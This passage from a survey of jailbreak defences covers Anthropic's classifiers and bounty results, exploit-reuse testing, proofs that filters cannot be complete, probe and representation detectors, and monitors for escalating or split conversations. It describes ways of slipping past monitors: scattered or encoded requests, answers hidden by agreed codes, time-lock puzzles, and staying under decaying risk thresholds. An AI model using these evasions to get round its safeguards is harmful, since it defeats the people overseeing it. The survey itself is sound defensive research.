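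The output classifier did better on jailbreaks made with unfamiliar methods than on those made with familiar ones. Anthropic suggests two reasons. The first is that the methods were new to the input classifier, but the answers they produced were not necessarily new to the output classifier, which fits the argument for judging outputs. The second is that the unfamiliar jailbreaks were more likely to damage the quality of the model's answers, and the odd results may have looked more suspicious. To the extent that the second reason is correct, the advantage would shrink against a new jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities intact.

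### Attacks on the first system

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering people up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic, 183 people actively tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. To count in full, a single method had to get answers to all ten questions, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

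Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which met this standard. Nine reports answered more than six questions. Anthropic estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the work. But the prototype was far too strict for public use because it would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

Anthropic also measured what each part of the system contributed, using a sample of the participants' prompts. About 14% succeeded against Claude's safety training alone. The input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the remaining attacks, reducing it to 0.5%. The 14% rate was low because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to avoid the safeguards, so the answers often didn't address the original question.

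A later version was more practical. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more of Claude.ai's traffic than the model did by itself, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This was the version that cut successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, as mentioned earlier. But the participants had attacked the prototype, so the contest result and the low refusal rate come from different systems.

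Anthropic's later summary of the first generation mentions one universal jailbreak found in a bug bounty. When the company paid people to attack a version with a low refusal rate, they found four jailbreaks that got it to answer every target question in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The attackers estimated that each took 27 hours to find on average.

### Judging the prompt and the answer together

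*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) describes these further attacks and sorts the main weaknesses into two groups. In a reconstruction attack, the user gets past the input classifier by scattering pieces of a request through harmless material and having the model reassemble them. In output obfuscation, the user has the model disguise its answer, sometimes so well that nobody could understand it without the prompt.

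For example, a reader could ask the publisher's chatbot to write about a flower show in which each flower stands for a suspect. The chatbot replies that the tulip has won first prize. A classifier that receives only this reply would label it as gardening news, but one that also receives the prompt can identify the suspect the tulip stands for.

Anthropic's new system uses an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt, then keeps rereading the prompt and answer together as the model writes. The company found that its existing input classifier could do this without special training. The exchange classifier also helps against reconstruction attacks, which split a harmful request into pieces, because the model often reassembles the pieces at the start of its answer and makes the request recognisable.

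Checking every answer with this larger classifier increased the cost of the safeguards by half. To reduce that cost, Anthropic used a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm only leads to a second check. In Anthropic's test, about 10% of traffic went to the larger classifier.

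The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the guarded model already produces internally while it writes. The probe therefore adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In tests on recorded attacks, the errors of the probe and the external classifier were more independent than those of two external classifiers, which makes combining their scores more useful.

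Anthropic tested each version by paying people to find universal jailbreaks. It called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The costs in the table are relative to the cost of the first system's classifiers, not the cost of running Claude.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
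|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and external classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in cost is much clearer than the improvement in security. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If the attempts were independent, testers would find one or none by chance about one time in nine. The real odds are probably higher, because many attempts came from the same people refining the same idea. The versions also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between tests.

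No one in the final test found a universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours. The paid testers who attacked the two-stage cascade also found none, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty programme can therefore miss jailbreaks that a better-equipped attacker would find.

### Testing whether an exploit works again

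An output classifier can detect a harmful answer without revealing why the model gave it. The prompt might contain a new universal exploit, or the model might have failed to refuse a plain request. To tell these cases apart, Piet and colleagues developed active monitoring, which extracts the suspected exploit from a prompt and tries it with other payloads.

1. A harm judge, which is a program that decides whether text is harmful, checks the model's original answer. If the answer is harmless, the process ends.
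2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, separates the prompt into exploit and payload and leaves a gap where the payload was.
3. The system fills the gap with ten harmful requests, one at a time, and sends each resulting prompt to a test model, Mistral-7B. Each request belongs to a different category of harm.
4. The harm judge checks the ten answers and labels the type of harm in each. If the answers contain at least five different types, the system classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak.

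The researchers chose ten requests that their test models consistently refused when asked directly but answered when well-known jailbreaks were added. A harmful answer is therefore evidence that the exploit worked.

Three invented cases show how the scoring works.

| Suspected exploit | Result with the ten requests | Types of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak | The model answers seven and refuses three | 7 | Jailbreak |
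| Narrow jailbreak | The model ignores the new requests and repeats the original harmful answer ten times | 1 | Not a jailbreak |
| No exploit, only a harmful request | The model refuses all ten | 0 | Not a jailbreak |

The system counts types of harm because counting harmful answers would be misleading. The narrow jailbreak produced ten harmful answers and the universal one produced seven, but the narrow jailbreak's answers were all of the same type, which shows that changing the payload had no effect.

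Piet and colleagues ran the system on their ten months of data and got a false positive rate of 1%. The system caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. The difference is mostly by design, because the first step discards failed attempts. The paper's introduction misprints the true positive rate as 4.1%, which is the share of harmful jailbreaks that the system missed, as the summary table correctly shows.

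The prompt-based detector that retrained itself every week did better on this data, catching 99.8% at the same false positive rate. But it did worse than active monitoring on GCG and AutoDAN, the two automated attacks absent from its training data. Among prompts that drew a harmful answer, it caught 14% of the GCG ones and 10% of the AutoDAN ones, while active monitoring caught 79% and 51%. Active monitoring also performed equally well throughout the ten months and needed no training or human labels.

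The method still missed about half of the harmful AutoDAN prompts and a fifth of the GCG prompts. The researchers traced these misses to the second step, in which GPT-4o-mini separates the exploit from the payload. It did this correctly for 95% of ordinary jailbreaks, but had trouble when part of the prompt was nonsense. If it leaves out part of a GCG string, for instance, the remaining text may no longer work as an exploit. In such cases the method judged the output correctly but failed because it misinterpreted the prompt.

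The two detectors can work together. Active monitoring caught 75% of the harmful jailbreaks that the prompt-based detector had missed. An analyst could examine the prompts it flags and add the genuine jailbreaks to the pattern database. Piet and colleagues recommend this over automatically retraining the prompt-based detector on active monitoring's results, because false alarms would become wrong labels in the training data.

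Active monitoring takes too much time and compute to run on every prompt. Each suspicious prompt requires one call to separate it, ten to generate answers and ten to judge them. Monitoring also begins only after the model has produced something harmful, so another check has to keep that first answer from the user.

### Narrow jailbreaks and mistaken judges

Active monitoring is designed to ignore narrow jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues argue that attackers use them less, because each takes effort to write and serves only one purpose. Yet narrow role-play stories made up a large part of the public collection they cleaned. A narrow jailbreak can also do serious damage if the one answer it unlocks is dangerous enough.

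A provider can still catch these cases. In the example with a score of 1, the harm judge had already flagged the original answer as harmful in the first step, and only the later universality test rejected the prompt. An output classifier would block the answer. The provider could also save such answers for analysts, but it would then have to separate narrow jailbreaks from plain requests that the model should have refused and from the harm judge's mistakes.

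Weak universal jailbreaks can fall below the threshold too. An exploit that works on only four of the ten requests scores at most 4, even if one of the four answers is extremely dangerous. Some very long exploits left Mistral with little or no room to reply, and the system treated the missing answers as harmless. A jailbreak that depends on an ability the small test model lacks, such as reading a difficult cipher, could fail all ten tests and still succeed against a large commercial model.

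Every step that judges an answer depends on the harm judge. Piet and colleagues compared six options and chose the most accurate, OpenAI's Moderation API, which wrongly flagged 1.14% of harmless responses in their tests. It sometimes reacted to words such as "wound" and "abuse" regardless of context. One false alarm came from a request to summarise research on how parents learn about child abuse, and another from a request to shorten the online profile of a self-described "amateur shark wrestler".

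The ten-payload test removes many, but not all, errors of this kind. If the supposed exploit is an instruction to shorten a sentence, the test model may shorten ten harmful sentences and produce ten harmful-looking results. Mistral also has fairly weak safety training. If it answered one harmful request without a jailbreak, it was more likely to answer others during the test. This could make an ordinary prompt look like a universal exploit.

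Judges can also miss harm. The judge in the MLCommons benchmark missed about one unsafe answer in six. A judge that made the same mistakes in a live system would let those answers through, whether or not the jailbreak was known.

People who know how a judge grades answers can tailor their prompts to score well. Anthropic's contest used a language model to grade answers against a rubric, a list of points that a detailed harmful answer would contain. Many of the most successful participants exploited the grading instead of defeating the classifiers. Some asked for very long answers, which earned points because of their length. Others rephrased a harmful question as a harmless one on a related subject and received general information that still matched part of the rubric. Anthropic concluded that many high-scoring answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggested.

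The rubric only decided who got paid, but a classifier that blocks answers also has to separate general science from instructions that someone could follow. If it blocks everything that shares vocabulary with a weapon recipe, it will block answers to many chemistry students. The later version of Anthropic's first system had a small effect on overall traffic, but it caused a more noticeable increase in refusals of harmless chemistry questions.

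### Disguised answers

An attacker who has the model disguise its answer also makes the model's task harder. Anthropic tested this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly. Under two jailbreaks that broke up the request and disguised the output, its accuracy fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Random guessing would give about 25%, so the first jailbreak left the model only slightly more accurate than guessing.

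This loss of accuracy offers some protection, particularly against people who lack the expertise to notice mistakes. But the large difference between the two jailbreaks makes that protection unreliable. Anthropic expects attackers to find disguises that preserve more of the model's ability, and a more capable model might make fewer errors with the same disguise.

### Answers that become harmful later

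Some answers are harmless on their own and become harmful only because of what the user does next. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "mosaic prompts" for requests that a user splits across separate conversations. For example, the ransomware that criminals use to lock a company's data encrypts files, but so do many legitimate programs, so encryption code alone is not a good reason to block an answer. Judging each answer more accurately would not help, because the forbidden material exists only in the combination.

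Glukhov and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a system allows only two fixed replies. If the user can make one stand for 0 and the other for 1, and the model follows the instructions accurately, the user can extract any text one binary digit at a time by asking repeated questions. An output filter that permits even two replies therefore cannot guarantee that no information gets out.

Mosaic prompts demand more from the attacker than an ordinary jailbreak, because the attacker has to know which components to request and how to put them together. Someone who already knows that much may gain little from the model, so Glukhov and colleagues say the danger has to be assessed case by case. It may be greater if the model passes its answers to other software, which could assemble the parts without the user's knowledge.

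### Theoretical limits on filtering

Better training improves classifiers, but researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, no classifier, however well trained, could stop every harmful answer.

Glukhov and colleagues consider a filter that examines only the output. They assume that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, that the user can decode the result and that the filter can't identify the code. They also treat an encoded version of a forbidden text as forbidden, since the user can recover the original.

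Suppose the publisher wants to allow "The weather was lovely" and block "The gardener did it". A user and the chatbot could agree on a code in which the first sentence means the second. The filter would then have to block the remark about the weather to be certain of stopping the secret. Some code could give any other harmless sentence a forbidden meaning too, so the publisher must either block everything or accept that any output the filter allows might carry forbidden content.

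A filter can still be useful even though the result rules out a guarantee. Real models make mistakes when they follow complicated codes, and most attackers don't use ideal ones. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that the proof does not cover a filter that can read the prompt, where the user normally has to explain the code. An exchange classifier is such a filter, but it may still face a request whose meaning is hard to establish, for example if the prompt contains a program that determines how the model should write its answer. A classic theorem in computer science shows that no general method can determine what every possible program will do. The theorem strictly applies to computers with unlimited memory, but malware analysts still struggle to predict the behaviour of real programs.

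*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that have less computing power than the model. Companies normally use such filters because one as large as the model would be expensive to run. The paper's proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of hiding a message so that reading it requires a long series of calculations. Each calculation depends on the previous one, so using more computers doesn't speed up the process. The puzzle's creator has a shortcut that gives the same result quickly.

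The researchers show that an attacker could hide a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hide the puzzle in a prompt that looks like ordinary text. They construct a model that recognises the hidden puzzle, solves it and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. If time-lock puzzles are as secure as cryptographers believe, the filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

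A second theorem, about outputs, shows that an answer can contain harm that no efficient program can detect in advance, although the harm appears when someone acts on the answer. This holds even if the filter reads both the prompt and the answer and has more computing time than the model. Ball and colleagues give a more concrete example, a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. Output filters are easy to build if harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem matters mainly for answers whose consequences are difficult to foresee.

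Both theorems prove only that some model exists for which filtering fails, not that it fails for Claude or any other particular model. They also give no estimate of how often a real attack would succeed. Ball and colleagues call the behaviour of the models in their proofs contrived. They defend the proofs by pointing out that criminals have exploited weaknesses that once seemed theoretical, including a flaw in Ethereum programs that led to the theft of over $60 million in 2016.

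The practical tests and the theorems are compatible. Anthropic's testers needed many hours to find serious weaknesses in its classifiers, and that much effort could deter most attackers, while the proofs concern whether any filter could exclude such weaknesses completely. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot guarantee its safety without access to its internal workings. The probe in Anthropic's 2026 system has some of that access, so their proof doesn't cover it, but it may still have weaknesses.

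## Detecting attacks from the way the model reacts

A model may react differently to a jailbreak than to an ordinary request, even if the exploit is new. Suppose the publisher's chatbot names the murderer when a reader sends the retired inspector paragraph, but refuses when the same paragraph contains a few typing errors. An ordinary question about the novel would probably get much the same answer with or without the errors. A detector could use this difference without having to recognise the paragraph or, like an output classifier, judge whether the answer is harmful. Other detectors look for differences in the numbers the model computes while processing the prompt.

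### Altering a prompt and comparing the answers

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector based on the assumption that attacks are more fragile than ordinary requests. Many jailbreaks depend on an elaborate template or on text that a program found by trial and error, so a small change may stop them from working.

1. JailGuard makes eight altered copies of the prompt. For each copy, it randomly chooses between adding punctuation, inserting meaningless markers, and translating the prompt into another language and back. Most of the markers go into the sentences with the most repeated words, because role-play jailbreaks tend to repeat their character's name and instructions.
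2. It sends the copies to the guarded model and computes an embedding of each answer.
3. It calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of answers. For each answer, it then rescales the list of similarities so that they add up to 1.
4. It compares the rescaled lists and flags the prompt if any two differ by more than 0.02.

The measure of difference in the last step is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two lists *P* and *Q*, it is

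*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*k*) × ln[*P*(*k*) / *Q*(*k*)]

The result is 0 if the lists are identical and rises as they differ more. The example below shows the calculation for three answers, using invented values.

| Answer to an altered copy | Similarity to answers 1, 2 and 3 | Rescaled list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Names the gardener as the murderer | 1, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.476, 0.429, 0.095 |
| 2. Names the gardener in other words | 0.9, 1, 0.2 | 0.429, 0.476, 0.095 |
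| 3. Refuses | 0.2, 0.2, 1 | 0.143, 0.143, 0.714 |

The divergence between the first two lists is about 0.005, which is below the threshold. The divergence between the first and third is about 0.85, so JailGuard flags the prompt. One refusal among the eight answers can therefore be enough to flag a prompt. If the model refuses all eight copies, the answers are similar and the divergence is low, so JailGuard has a separate rule that flags such prompts.

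The researchers tested the detector on 6,000 harmless text prompts and 4,000 text attacks that had worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. It classified 86.14% of these 10,000 prompts correctly. The text attacks covered twelve known types: seven jailbreak methods and five prompt injections. The full study also covers three types that use images.

JailGuard caught 86.1% of the text attacks but flagged about 13.8% of the harmless prompts, far above the 0.1% to 1% false positive rates at which Piet and colleagues tested their detectors. Its accuracy may also be lower on new attacks, because JailGuard's developers used 70% of the dataset to choose the alterations and the threshold, then reported results for the whole dataset. They warn that the detector may fail on attacks it has not been tuned for.

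Many of the false alarms came from open-ended questions. If someone asks for names for a group chat, the model may suggest different names each time, even if the prompt is unchanged. JailGuard also missed attacks close to the boundary of what the model refuses. One asked for help with a smuggling scene in a story, and the model treated it as an ordinary request. Small alterations to the prompt don't expose this kind of jailbreak because it doesn't depend on exact wording.

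Checking a prompt, even a harmless one, takes one or two seconds if the developer generates all eight answers at once. It uses 3,600 to 4,000 tokens, which cost about one US cent at GPT-3.5 prices. In a smaller test, increasing the number of copies from 2 to 32 raised the share of attacks caught from 66% to 100%, but it also gave harmless prompts more chances to produce one odd answer. Overall accuracy was usually highest with 6 to 14 copies.

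JailGuard's researchers reported 82.9% accuracy on attacks that combine text and images, but the detector did much worse in a later comparison. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured an AUROC of 0.48 for it on three other collections of such attacks. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. JailGuard's researchers recommend adjusting the settings for each system, and unsuitable settings may explain part of the gap.

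### Hidden representations and probes

A language model processes text in a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, and the next layer uses these lists, called hidden representations, to compute new ones. The model predicts the next word from the last token's final representation, which therefore summarises much of what the model has extracted from the prompt, including information that affects whether it will answer or refuse.

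A probe, such as the one in Anthropic's 2026 system, is a small classifier that takes hidden representations as its input. The simplest type, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the representation **x** by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **x** + *b*))

For example, if the representation is (3, 1), the weights are (1, −1) and the constant is −1, the total is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and the probability is about 73%. Training the probe means adjusting the weights and the constant until the probabilities match the labels on a set of prompts. Real representations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is still tiny compared with running the model.

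Probes may have an advantage over a separate classifier, which may not read every cipher that the guarded model understands. The guarded model has to decode the request before it can answer, so its hidden representations might reveal the request's meaning. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as classifiers built from language models, using a fraction of the compute. But no method did best on every change in the type of input, and deliberate attacks still got past all of them more than 1% of the time.

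A probe learns any difference that separates its two groups of training prompts, and the difference may have nothing to do with attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* tested this with two collections of harmless prompts. A probe on an early layer was better at telling the two harmless collections apart (AUROC 0.87) than at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones (AUROC 0.64). A probe on a middle layer was much better at detecting harm and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts, but it blocked none of 300 when the researchers used an attack that adapted to the defence.

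*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found a similar problem in probes that detect planted instructions. Their median AUROC was 0.99 in the usual test but fell to 0.87 when the researchers compared each attack with a clean copy of the same conversation. A probe's score on the usual test can therefore partly reflect the surrounding conversation. Training on such matched pairs raised the median to 0.98 for applications that had appeared in the training data.

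### Fixed directions and paths through the layers

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, tried to identify what a jailbreak changes inside the model. They subtracted the hidden representations of harmless prompts from those of harmful ones and extracted the direction that accounted for most of the difference, which they called the toxic concept. A similar comparison between jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts gave a second direction, the jailbreak concept. The words closest to the toxic concept included "danger", while those closest to the jailbreak concept included "sure" and "yes".

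The toxic concept was active in jailbreaks as well as plain harmful prompts. This suggests that the jailbreaks left the harmful request visible to the model and added something that made it more likely to comply. The detector therefore flags a prompt only if both concepts are active at particular layers. A plain harmful request activates only the toxic concept, and the model's safety training can deal with it.

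JBShield needed 30 jailbreak prompts for calibration and classified an average of 95% of prompts correctly across nine attack methods and five open models. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tested it against attackers who knew its detection rule and found it weaker than those results suggested.

A detector that uses one or two fixed layers can miss changes elsewhere in the model. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, instead follow a prompt through all the layers. Their method, MTK, starts with a reference set of 800 harmless prompts and 800 plainly harmful ones. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by how close their representations are to the new prompt's, then records how far down the list the nearest harmless prompts appear. The standard version averages the positions of the ten nearest harmless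 prompts.

A simplified version uses only the position of the nearest harmless prompt. An ordinary question might produce the positions 1, 1, 2 and 1 at four successive layers. A jailbreak might produce 3, 40, 65 and 2, because its closest neighbours are harmful prompts in the middle layers and harmless ones near the end. The researchers observed this general pattern and suggest that the harmful request dominates at first, and the exploit then moves the model towards answering. The exact layers vary between attacks and models.

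MTK then finds unusual sequences of positions with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits its training examples at random. An unusual sequence tends to end up alone after fewer splits than a typical one, so the number of splits measures how unusual it is. The researchers trained the forest only on sequences from harmless prompts.

Across ten attack methods and four open models, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.94. It did better than seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations. In one test, it caught 95% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 5%, and flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as one about Harry Potter's criminal history.

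Some of the reference prompts resembled the test prompts, which may have improved the results. A quarter of the harmless reference set came from the same collection of alarming-sounding questions as the test, and about a third of the harmful set came from the collection that supplied the requests inside the jailbreaks. When the researchers varied the sources of the reference prompts, the average AUROC was 0.88.

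The team that designed MTK also tested attackers with full knowledge of the detector. Four earlier detectors that use the model's internal signals caught between 0% and 28% of these attacks, while MTK caught 76% on one model and 85% on another. MTK's calculation is harder to work backwards from because it keeps only the order of the neighbours, not their exact distances. However, the same team designed the attacks, and outsiders might find better ones.

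### Whether jailbreaks share an internal signature

If every successful jailbreak changed the model in the same way, a probe trained on known methods could also detect new families. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025) with 10,800 jailbreak attempts. They used 35 attack methods, 300 harmful requests and five open models. They trained linear and more complex probes to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether an attempt would succeed.

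The probes worked fairly well on methods in their training data. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of the training data in turn. The table gives the average accuracy on the omitted methods as a range because accuracy varied with the type of probe.

| Model | Accuracy on familiar methods | Average accuracy on omitted methods |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | At least 70% | 47% to 61% |
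| Llama 3.1 8B | Over 80% | 55% to 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Over 80% | 55% to 64% |
| Ministral 8B | Over 80% | 74% to 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | At least 70% | 41% to 51% |

Some probes scored below the 50% expected from chance on particular methods, perhaps because a feature that accompanied success in one kind of attack accompanied failure in another. Ministral, which had no specific safety training according to the researchers, was the exception. Half the attack methods succeeded against it at least 26% of the time, compared with 2% to 10% for the other models. Its probes may have been trained on more varied successes, or jailbreaks may work in more similar ways on a model with weak safeguards because they have less to overcome.

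Kirch and colleagues changed the models' hidden representations in the direction that a probe had linked to failed jailbreaks, then sent the models 100 plain harmful requests. The average share that the models answered fell from 21.0% to 4.8%. So a feature found by a probe can influence compliance and still be of little use for predicting whether an unfamiliar attack will succeed.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features, but say a universal signature might exist that their probes couldn't detect. Their probes also had a harder task than most detectors, because they compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones, and both kinds contained a harmful request. A detector that separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts can use the presence of a harmful request, even if the exploits have nothing else in common.

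Most evidence for a shared signature comes from this easier comparison. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found small but consistent differences between jailbreaks and harmless prompts across the model's layers. A defence based on these differences stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left 94 of 100 harmless prompts alone. But the training and test jailbreaks came originally from the same collection, so there is little evidence that the defence would work on new families of jailbreak.

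The evidence that probes can recognise unfamiliar methods is better for prompt injection. *BASIS* (2026) trained a separate probe on each of six attack types and tested it on the other five. In every test, the probe ranked all the attacks above all the clean prompts. However, all six types put an instruction where the model should find only data, an obvious common feature that jailbreaks lack. The types also overlap, since one combines several techniques.

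### Learning only what is normal

If new jailbreaks lack a common signature, a defender could try to learn what harmless prompts have in common and flag everything else. This kind of detector needs no examples of attacks. It can catch a new family of jailbreaks if their prompts are unusual enough, but it will also flag harmless prompts that are unusual for other reasons.

*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) applies this idea to the model's hidden representations. Its detector, FrameShield, separates the part that represents the user's goal from the part that represents how the prompt presents it. It learns the usual ways of presenting a request from about 1,200 harmless prompts, then measures how much of a new prompt's presentation those patterns don't explain. In the publisher's case, asking about the murderer would be the goal and the retired inspector's memoirs would be the presentation, so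 the detector could flag the memoirs without a rule about murderers. One version also uses harmful prompts to choose which layer to examine, which improved accuracy in most cases.

Other detectors of this kind measure the prompt itself instead of the guarded model's reaction to it. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) used three embedding models and about 40,000 harmless prompts. For each embedding model, they calculated four measures of how a new prompt fits among its harmless neighbours, such as whether it falls within the area they normally occupy. A program then learned the normal range of these twelve numbers and flagged prompts outside it.

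This detector did well on 18 collections of test data covering jailbreaks, hate speech and other harmful text. When set to catch 95% of the harmful prompts in OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, it also flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing detector. But the harmless prompts came from the same three sources as the training data, while the harmful ones came from elsewhere. Even polite social media posts differ from instructions to a chatbot, so the detector may partly have recognised the source of the text rather than harmful content.

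It did reduce mistaken refusals by 75% compared with traditional methods on OR-Bench, which tests whether systems wrongly refuse harmless prompts. Although it was trained only on English text, its performance varied by less than 2% across more than 14 languages.

SelfGuard, from Jing and colleagues, learns from harmless pairs of images and text and from artificial attacks it creates by altering them. It may swap the text for a description of another image, insert a harmful concept or add a suspicious template. From these examples, the detector learns which departures from normal to treat as dangerous. The examples also introduce assumptions about what an attack looks like, so a new family of attacks that shows none of these departures might get through.

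Ganguly and colleagues argue that jailbreaks have to depart from typical language to exploit a model. This is plausible for nonsense strings and elaborate role play, but less so for praise, moral appeals or a request split into innocent questions. *AdaptiveGuard*, which also looks for unusual prompts, missed some new harmful subjects because the prompts did not look unusual. Such a detector could also flag harmless prompts. If the publisher launched a science fiction series, questions about spaceships would look abnormal until someone updated the detector.

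### Who can use these detectors

A probe needs access to a model's hidden representations, which a company has if it runs the model itself. Companies that pay to use someone else's model usually receive only the answers, so they can't use a probe unless the provider offers one. They could run the prompt through an open model and examine that model instead, but the two models might react differently to the same jailbreak.

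| Detector | What it uses | Needs the model's internals? | Examples of attacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | Answers to eight altered prompts | No | Known attacks, to choose its settings |
| Probes tested by Kirch and colleagues | Representation of the last token | Yes | Successful and failed jailbreaks |
| JBShield | Two directions at chosen layers | Yes | 30 jailbreaks, plus plain harmful prompts |
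| MTK | Nearest neighbours at every layer | Yes | No jailbreaks, but 800 plain harmful prompts |
| FrameShield | How the prompt presents its goal | Yes | None for the basic version |
| *Trust The Typical* | Three separate embedding models | No | None |
| SelfGuard | Separate image and text features | No | Artificial examples only |

Even with full access, a developer can't simply move a trained probe to another model, because the same position in the list of numbers can have a different meaning there. The developer has to train a new probe for the other model. After retraining a model, the developer would probably also have to check its existing probe. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that applies one fixed cybersecurity policy to one model. Extending this approach to biological weapons would require new training data, a new policy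 and new tests. The researchers would like to develop probes that accept a written description of what to detect, so that changing the policy would not require a new probe.

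## Monitoring sequences of prompts, conversations and accounts

A detector that judges one message at a time would probably miss a reader who gets a novel's ending from the publisher's chatbot by asking twenty innocent-looking questions. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes the intent behind such attacks as spread across the dialogue and absent from any single message.

A defender has to compare messages to find the intent, and which messages to compare depends on the attack. If a conversation escalates slowly, the evidence is in its earlier messages. If a user splits a task across conversations, the defender needs that user's history, and if the parts come from several accounts, the defender needs the traffic from all of them. A new jailbreak method may first appear as a few odd prompts from unrelated users, and the pattern is visible only when someone compares them.

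### Conversations that escalate

Attackers succeed much more often when they can use several messages. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites tests in which people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that let through fewer than 10% of single-message attacks.

The simplest way to monitor a conversation is to check each message separately and flag the conversation if any message looks harmful. This can miss slow escalation, and the false alarms add up. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless conversations with twenty messages. Giving the detector the whole conversation at once doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) compared the two approaches on 2,400 conversations, using a detector trained only on single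 prompts. In one configuration, checking messages separately missed about 5% of the attacks but flagged 89% of the harmless conversations. Checking whole conversations missed 11% of the attacks and flagged 75% of the harmless conversations, which is still too many for a public service.

Other monitors keep a running score. *HRGuard* (2026) describes one for conversations in which someone uses an AI to manipulate another person, for example to gain their trust and then take their money. A language model labels each turn, and each label has a weight. Help with financial grooming adds 5 points, help with isolating the victim adds 3, and a safe refusal subtracts 4. The default thresholds are 5 for a single turn and 6 for the cumulative score, which fades over time.

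Suppose the cumulative score keeps 80% of its value from one turn to the next. Three turns worth 3 points each give totals of 3, 5.4 and 7.32, so the third crosses the threshold of 6 although no turn reaches 5 by itself. But if every turn is worth only 1 point, the total stays below 5 however long the conversation lasts, so a patient attacker could avoid crossing the threshold. If the score faded more slowly, the monitor would catch more of these attacks, but long harmless conversations would also accumulate more points.

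*THRD* (2026) also checks each of the model's answers after the user has received it, then uses the result to adjust the risk score for the next message. Checking afterwards avoids delaying the answer, but it assumes that one partly helpful answer rarely completes a gradual attack. This approach would be a poor choice if a single answer could cause serious harm.

Any method that reduces a conversation to one number loses information. An average can stay low if a user surrounds one dangerous request with many harmless ones. A monitor called TurnGate looks for the earliest point at which an answer would complete a harmful capability. In the publisher's case, it would allow the first nineteen answers if they still left several suspects, and block the answer that left only one.

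### Tasks split into harmless parts

Splitting a task is especially useful to someone who controls an agent, a language model that works through a task in steps and can use tools such as email. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor that rereads the conversation after each new message and evaluates what the requests would achieve together. They tested it on DecomposedHarm, a collection of harmful tasks they had divided into apparently harmless requests. Mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the attacks harder to recognise.

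Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, turned 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones from this collection into full conversations. Each harmful task had three to thirteen parts, with a median of seven. A language model played the agent and made up the results from its tools. The researchers compared 17 versions of different monitors, including the sequential one.

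Monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.95. But a monitor can get a perfect AUROC even if it raises the alarm after the damage is done, so Pramod and colleagues also measured whether the first alarm fell within a "harm window", which starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the attacker's overall goal.

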